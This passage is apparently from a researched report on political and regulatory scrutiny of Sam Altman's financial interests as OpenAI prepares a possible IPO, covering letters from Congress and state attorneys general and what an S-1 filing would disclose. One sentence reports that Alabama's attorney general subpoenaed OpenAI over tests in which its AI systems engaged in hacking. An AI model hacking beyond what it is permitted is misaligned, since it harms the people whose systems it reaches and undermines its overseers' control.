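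OpenAI did not immediately comment when asked about the letter, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. Neither OpenAI nor the committee appears to have said publicly whether the company provided the briefing or any documents. The House Oversight Committee listed no follow-up letter to OpenAI on its website between mid-June and late July 2026.

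### The letter from ten states

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. The Journal, which had seen a copy, named only six of the states. *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, lists all ten: Montana, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia.

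The letter accuses Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". The attorneys general presented the self-dealing as fact, though they relied partly on the Journal's reporting and no court had found that he engaged in it. They also argued that Altman's interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance because he owns no direct equity in the company. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

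Their most original argument is that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares. Many pension funds invest through index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, roughly in proportion to its size. OpenAI is so large that it would probably join the main lists soon after going public, and these pension funds would then own part of it, whatever their managers thought of Altman.

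A pension fund with $10 billion in an index fund would own $100 million of OpenAI if OpenAI made up 1% of the index. If OpenAI were worth $850 billion and overpaid a supplier by $1 billion, the pension fund's share of the loss would be about $118,000. But if the resulting scandal reduced OpenAI's share price by 10%, the pension fund would lose $10 million. A loss of confidence in OpenAI's management is therefore a greater danger to pensioners than the cost of a single bad contract.

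The attorneys general want OpenAI to publish its conflicts, material relationships and transactions with executives so that investors can decide whether to buy its shares. This information is less useful to investors who have to buy the shares, because they cannot use it to stay away. They could still benefit, because other investors would take the conflicts into account when they set the price, and OpenAI's directors might be more careful if they knew the public would see each deal.

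The SEC declined to comment on the letter, according to Reuters. The attorneys general also wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist", but reviewing an S-1 gives the agency limited power to stop it. SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know and can demand changes to the document, but they do not normally decide whom a company may hire or what its chief executive may own. The SEC usually publishes its questions and the company's answers only after the review ends, so outsiders may not learn for some time whether the letter had any effect.

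State attorneys general can also issue subpoenas. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over tests that had led to hacking by its AI systems. He wanted to find out whether the company had violated the state's consumer-protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That investigation does not concern Altman's investments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI's charity and have the clearest authority over its dealings with insiders, did not sign the letter to the SEC.

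### The charge of partisanship

All the officials behind the two letters are Republicans. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency in 2025, and both letters appeared while Musk's lawyers were making similar accusations in court. The Wall Street Journal reported that critics of Musk say he and other competitors are trying to turn regulators and the public against OpenAI. *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing*, an article on the left-leaning news site Raw Story, contrasted the Republicans' interest in Altman with the Trump family's foreign business income.

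But Altman is an odd target for a purely partisan attack, because he gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and, like Musk, has generally supported Republican efforts to write AI rules that suit the industry. There is also no evidence that Musk asked for either letter. Both letters cite the Journal's April investigation, which by itself could explain their timing.

Favouritism towards Musk seems more plausible than hostility to Altman's politics. One test is whether the same officials ask similar questions about SpaceX, since Musk also runs several companies that do business with one another. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's finances about a week before the states wrote about OpenAI. Whatever the officials' motives, their main requests were reasonable, because any large investor would want to read OpenAI's conflict policy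 and know which suppliers its chief executive partly owns.

### What the S-1 would reveal

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially, which lets the SEC's staff review it in private. OpenAI would normally have to publish it at least 15 days before starting to market the shares to investors. The table shows what the public version would probably contain about Altman, based on the SEC's usual disclosure rules.

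| Subject | What a public S-1 would probably show |
|---|---|
| Helion | Its agreements with OpenAI and Altman's interest in them |
| Cerebras | Perhaps the contract, but not Altman's shares |
| Merge Labs | Perhaps OpenAI's investment, but not necessarily Altman's seat on Merge's board |
| Altman's stake in OpenAI | Any shares he can vote or sell, but probably not his small indirect interest through Y Combinator |
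| Conflict policy | How OpenAI reviews and approves related-party transactions |
| Abandoned deals, such as the talks with Stoke Space | Nothing |
| His other investments | Nothing |

An S-1 would therefore be most useful for learning about Helion. It could disclose the agreements' financial terms and might indicate who approved them. But it would not provide the full list of Altman's investments that the directors who dismissed him said they lacked.

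The leaked figures contain little information about Altman. Related parties reportedly received 45% of OpenAI's spending in early 2026, but little of it can have gone to Helion, which has never supplied OpenAI with power, and Altman owns too few shares in Cerebras to make it a related party. Chang expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio, but that depends on OpenAI publishing the filing.

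In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Reports in June had already given 2027 as the likely date, but they said Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). When OpenAI filed for an IPO, it also said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*). The delay keeps Altman's interests private for longer, though there is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the listing for that reason.

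OpenAI does not appear to have published an S-1 since then. A long enough delay could change what the S-1 has to cover, because its section on related-party transactions goes back only three financial years. If OpenAI published the S-1 in 2027, after closing its 2026 accounts, the section would start in 2024 and include the first agreement with Helion. If OpenAI waited until after closing its 2027 accounts, the section would start in 2025 and could omit that agreement unless it was still in force.
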